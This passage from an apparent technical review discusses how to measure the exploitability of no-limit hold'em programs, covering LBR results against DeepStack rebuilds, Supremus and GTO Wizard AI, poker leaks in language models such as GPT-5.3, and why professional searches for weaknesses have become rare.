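One obstacle to training an opponent against these programs is how slowly some of them play. *OpenHoldem* presents a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes 3.8 milliseconds per decision. If it makes three decisions a hand, it can play ten million hands in about 32 hours. ReBeL averaged just under two seconds a hand when it played itself, so a single copy could need more than 200 days to play as many. Running many copies would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The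 programs that solve during play, which are the hardest to exploit, therefore also take the most computation to train an opponent against.

Even after a long training run, a learned opponent can miss a weakness in a program. Suppose the program loses heavily to a flop raise followed by an all-in bet on the turn, but each action loses money without the other. A learner that chooses at random among ten options at each decision will try the combination in only one of every 100 hands that reach the situation. Because the flop raise usually loses, training will make the learner raise less often, and it will try the combination even more rarely. A professional who suspected that the program misjudged the pot could try the combination immediately.

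A learned opponent's winnings, like LBR's, give only a lower bound on exploitability. If the learned opponent loses, it may just have trained too briefly or settled on the wrong strategy.

### LBR's results against later programs

LBR has continued to lose to programs that don't rely on a precomputed abstraction. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) tested their program, Supremus, and a version of DeepStack they had rebuilt from its published description. The table shows results in mbb/hand, with margins of one standard error. *OpenHoldem* gives no margin for its program.

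| Program | LBR's result against it | Its result against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt DeepStack | −536 ± 68 | −63 ± 40 |
| Supremus | −951 ± 96 | +176 ± 44 |
| *OpenHoldem*'s learned program | −336 | +111 |

Student of Games, a program that plays chess and Go as well as poker, also beat both LBR and Slumbot.

Zarick and colleagues take the first column as evidence that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack, but this inference is weak. LBR's losses show only that it failed to find a weakness in either program, and its larger loss to Supremus doesn't mean that Supremus is less exploitable. In these tests, LBR could only fold or call. A program that bets well against an opponent who never bets will win more, whether or not it has weaknesses elsewhere. The tests also couldn't show how Supremus responds to an unusual bet, because LBR never made one.

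The rebuilt DeepStack shows how little LBR's losses can mean. LBR had won thousands of mbb/hand from the 2016 Slumbot and lost to the rebuilt program, but Slumbot did at least as well as that program when the two played each other. Slumbot led by 63 mbb/hand, only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. *OpenHoldem* reports another rebuilt DeepStack, which beat Slumbot by 103. In a separate test, a version that did half as much calculation before each action lost to Slumbot by 224. The quality of a rebuilt program evidently depends on details like this, so neither result is strong evidence about the original DeepStack.

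*OpenHoldem* makes a more cautious claim about its own learned program. LBR lost to the program over 40,000 hands, but the researchers wrote that this did not prove it flawless. They also described how to train an opponent against a program, which would have been a harder test, but reported no result from such an opponent.

### Solver-based programs in 2026

GTO Wizard AI, which belongs to a company that sells poker study tools, is probably the strongest program that researchers can now test against. It solves each situation during play with the help of neural networks and can handle many stack and bet sizes. Provost, Ilenic and their co-authors, who work for the company, report that it beat Slumbot in 2022 by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

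They call it the strongest no-limit hold'em program. But Supremus had beaten Slumbot by 17.6 bb/100 over the same number of hands, and luck could easily explain the difference between the two results. The two programs have no published match against each other.

Provost and colleagues also say that GTO Wizard AI has close to zero exploitability, but they don't report a measurement. A program that solves accurately during play should have far smaller leaks than Claudico or Slumbot, though nobody knows how small.

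The very low exploitability figures in the literature usually refer to something smaller than the whole game. Zarick and colleagues write that Supremus reaches an exploitability of 3 mbb/hand, which must refer to the simplified problem it solves before acting, not to its play over a full hand. ReBeL's developers measured exploitability exactly, but in a reduced game that began on the turn with one set of four shared cards and allowed at most three raise sizes.

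Researchers are also working on programs that look for an opponent's mistakes during play, as the professionals did. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that adjusts to an opponent by studying the hands they have already played. It won more from deliberately flawed opponents while remaining competitive with equilibrium strategies. But the paper reports results only for Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which use decks of three and six cards. Searching for a program's weaknesses in full no-limit hold'em from the hands played alone is a much larger problem.

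### Leaks in language models

General-purpose language models are easier to beat. Provost and colleagues had 14 of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, without calculating tools. After a correction for luck, GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, about twice the 65 bb/100 lost by a player who always folds. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 16 bb/100.

Each loss is also an estimated lower bound on the model's exploitability. A best response could win far more, because GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and so gains nothing when a model chooses between reasonable actions at the wrong rates. Provost and colleagues point this out and think the models are probably highly exploitable because they mix their actions too little.

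When GPT-5.3 is in the big blind and faces an open, it reraises only its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An opponent who notices this can fold to its reraises more often. If the opponent opens to 250 chips and the model reraises to 900, calling costs 650 chips for a final pot of 1,800, assuming no more betting. A hand with a 40% chance of winning against a balanced range gains 70 chips on average by calling. If its chance against the model's real range is only 30%, calling loses 110 chips on average, so folding saves more than a big blind.

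The researchers could see this pattern because they knew the model's cards. A human opponent would see the cards only at showdown, but the pattern is so simple that they might guess it after a few showdowns. Les described the reverse leak in Claudico, whose limps revealed weak hands instead of strong ones.

GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. These mistakes certainly lose it chips, but they give an opponent much less to exploit, because the opponent can't tell when they happen.

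Better instructions make the models lose less. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a guide written by experienced players to give the model advice for its current situation and limit it to reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI instead of 13.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 instead of 20.4. Both losses are smaller than Slumbot's 19.4.

These results don't show that the guided models have fewer leaks than Slumbot, because GTO Wizard AI was not searching for leaks in either. The guide may also add leaks. It sorts bets using 46 thresholds for how much pressure they put on the player, and its code is public. An opponent could read the thresholds and bet just above or below them, much as opponents of the early no-limit programs exploited the boundaries between bet sizes. Whether this would work depends on how closely the models follow the guide, and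 the published matches did not test it. Newer models may also play better than those in these two studies.

### No second search on the scale of 2017

As of December 2026, no professional team appears to have spent as long searching a later program for weaknesses as one spent on Libratus. Provost and colleagues explain that such matches are rare because organisers have to pay top professionals enough to give up lucrative high-stakes games, and because the matches have to last for weeks to reduce the effect of luck. Smaller research groups can't afford this. Matches between programs are much cheaper, and GTO Wizard's public interface now lets researchers arrange them without building a strong opponent.

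A new search for weaknesses could be faster than the old ones. The GTO Wizard interface reports luck-corrected scores, which Provost and colleagues say need a tenth as many hands to reach the same precision as raw scores. To help players judge a single tactic, the organisers would have to calculate the correction separately for each tactic and show it to the players after every session. In 2017, the human team had only its raw results when it decided to spend a day reraising Libratus.
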